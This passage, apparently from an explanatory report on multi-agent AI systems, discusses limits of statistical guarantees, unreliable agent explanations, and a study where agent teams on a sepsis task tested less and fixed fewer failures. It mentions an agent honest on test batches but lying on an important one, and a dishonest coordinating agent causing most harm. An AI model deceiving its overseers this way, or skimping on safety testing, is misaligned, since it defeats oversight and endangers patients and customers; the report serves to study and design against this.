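The guarantee assumes that the old and new questions are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them was equally likely. A new supplier or an updated model could violate this, and so could an agent that is honest on the test batches and lies about an important one. The guarantee also holds only for a round chosen in advance, so it doesn't cover stopping each debate as soon as one option remains. Wang and colleagues tried this, and the answers reached before the last round were 90.0–96.8% accurate across the eight subjects.

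Even when the guarantee applies, it holds on average over all questions and may not hold for the cases where the system acts alone. If 5% of batches were contaminated, a system that called every batch clean would have 95% coverage but never catch a contaminated one. The manufacturer would therefore need separate guarantees for contaminated and clean batches, and would still have to choose the acceptable error rates based on her costs.

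### Explanations and responsibility

Reading the agents' explanations may not expose the remaining errors. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) found that giving a reviewing model access to the agents' reasoning and the evidence did not reliably stop it from accepting unsupported conclusions. An explanation may also not show why an agent holds its view, since the agents in Batra and colleagues' debates often switched answers before writing any reasoning. Explanations are still useful for finding claims to check against the original documents and for spotting evidence that two agents share.

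Someone has to do that checking, but each agent in a team may leave it to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. The task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

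With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. How a model behaves on its own, or in a team on another task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

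Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, so they discovered fewer of its failures, and they were less likely to fix the ones they found. Across the five models, the single agent's advantage fell from 24 points to 4 after adjustment for testing, discovery and attempted fixes. This is a statistical association, and a language model that knew each run's outcome labeled the behavior. On the news task, the same behavior consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

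Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Neither did a group chat, or telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and make one programmer responsible for meeting it, with authority to change any part of the program. This brought the sepsis results back into the single agent's range and closed most of the gap on the news task for every model except one. The specification alone helped less and didn't increase testing, so it probably worked by making the agents more cautious. All the models came from Anthropic, and the safer programs necessarily did worse on the competing business goal.

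The manufacturer could likewise make one agent responsible for checking whether the reports together justify shipping a batch. That agent would need to see the evidence behind every report, because A, B and C each know only their own part. Giving one agent this authority is dangerous, since a dishonest agent did the most harm in Abedini and colleagues' experiments when it coordinated the group. The manufacturer can limit the danger by letting the agent send a batch to the inspector but not ship one. A needless referral would then lead only to the cost of an inspection and the risk that the inspector makes a mistake.
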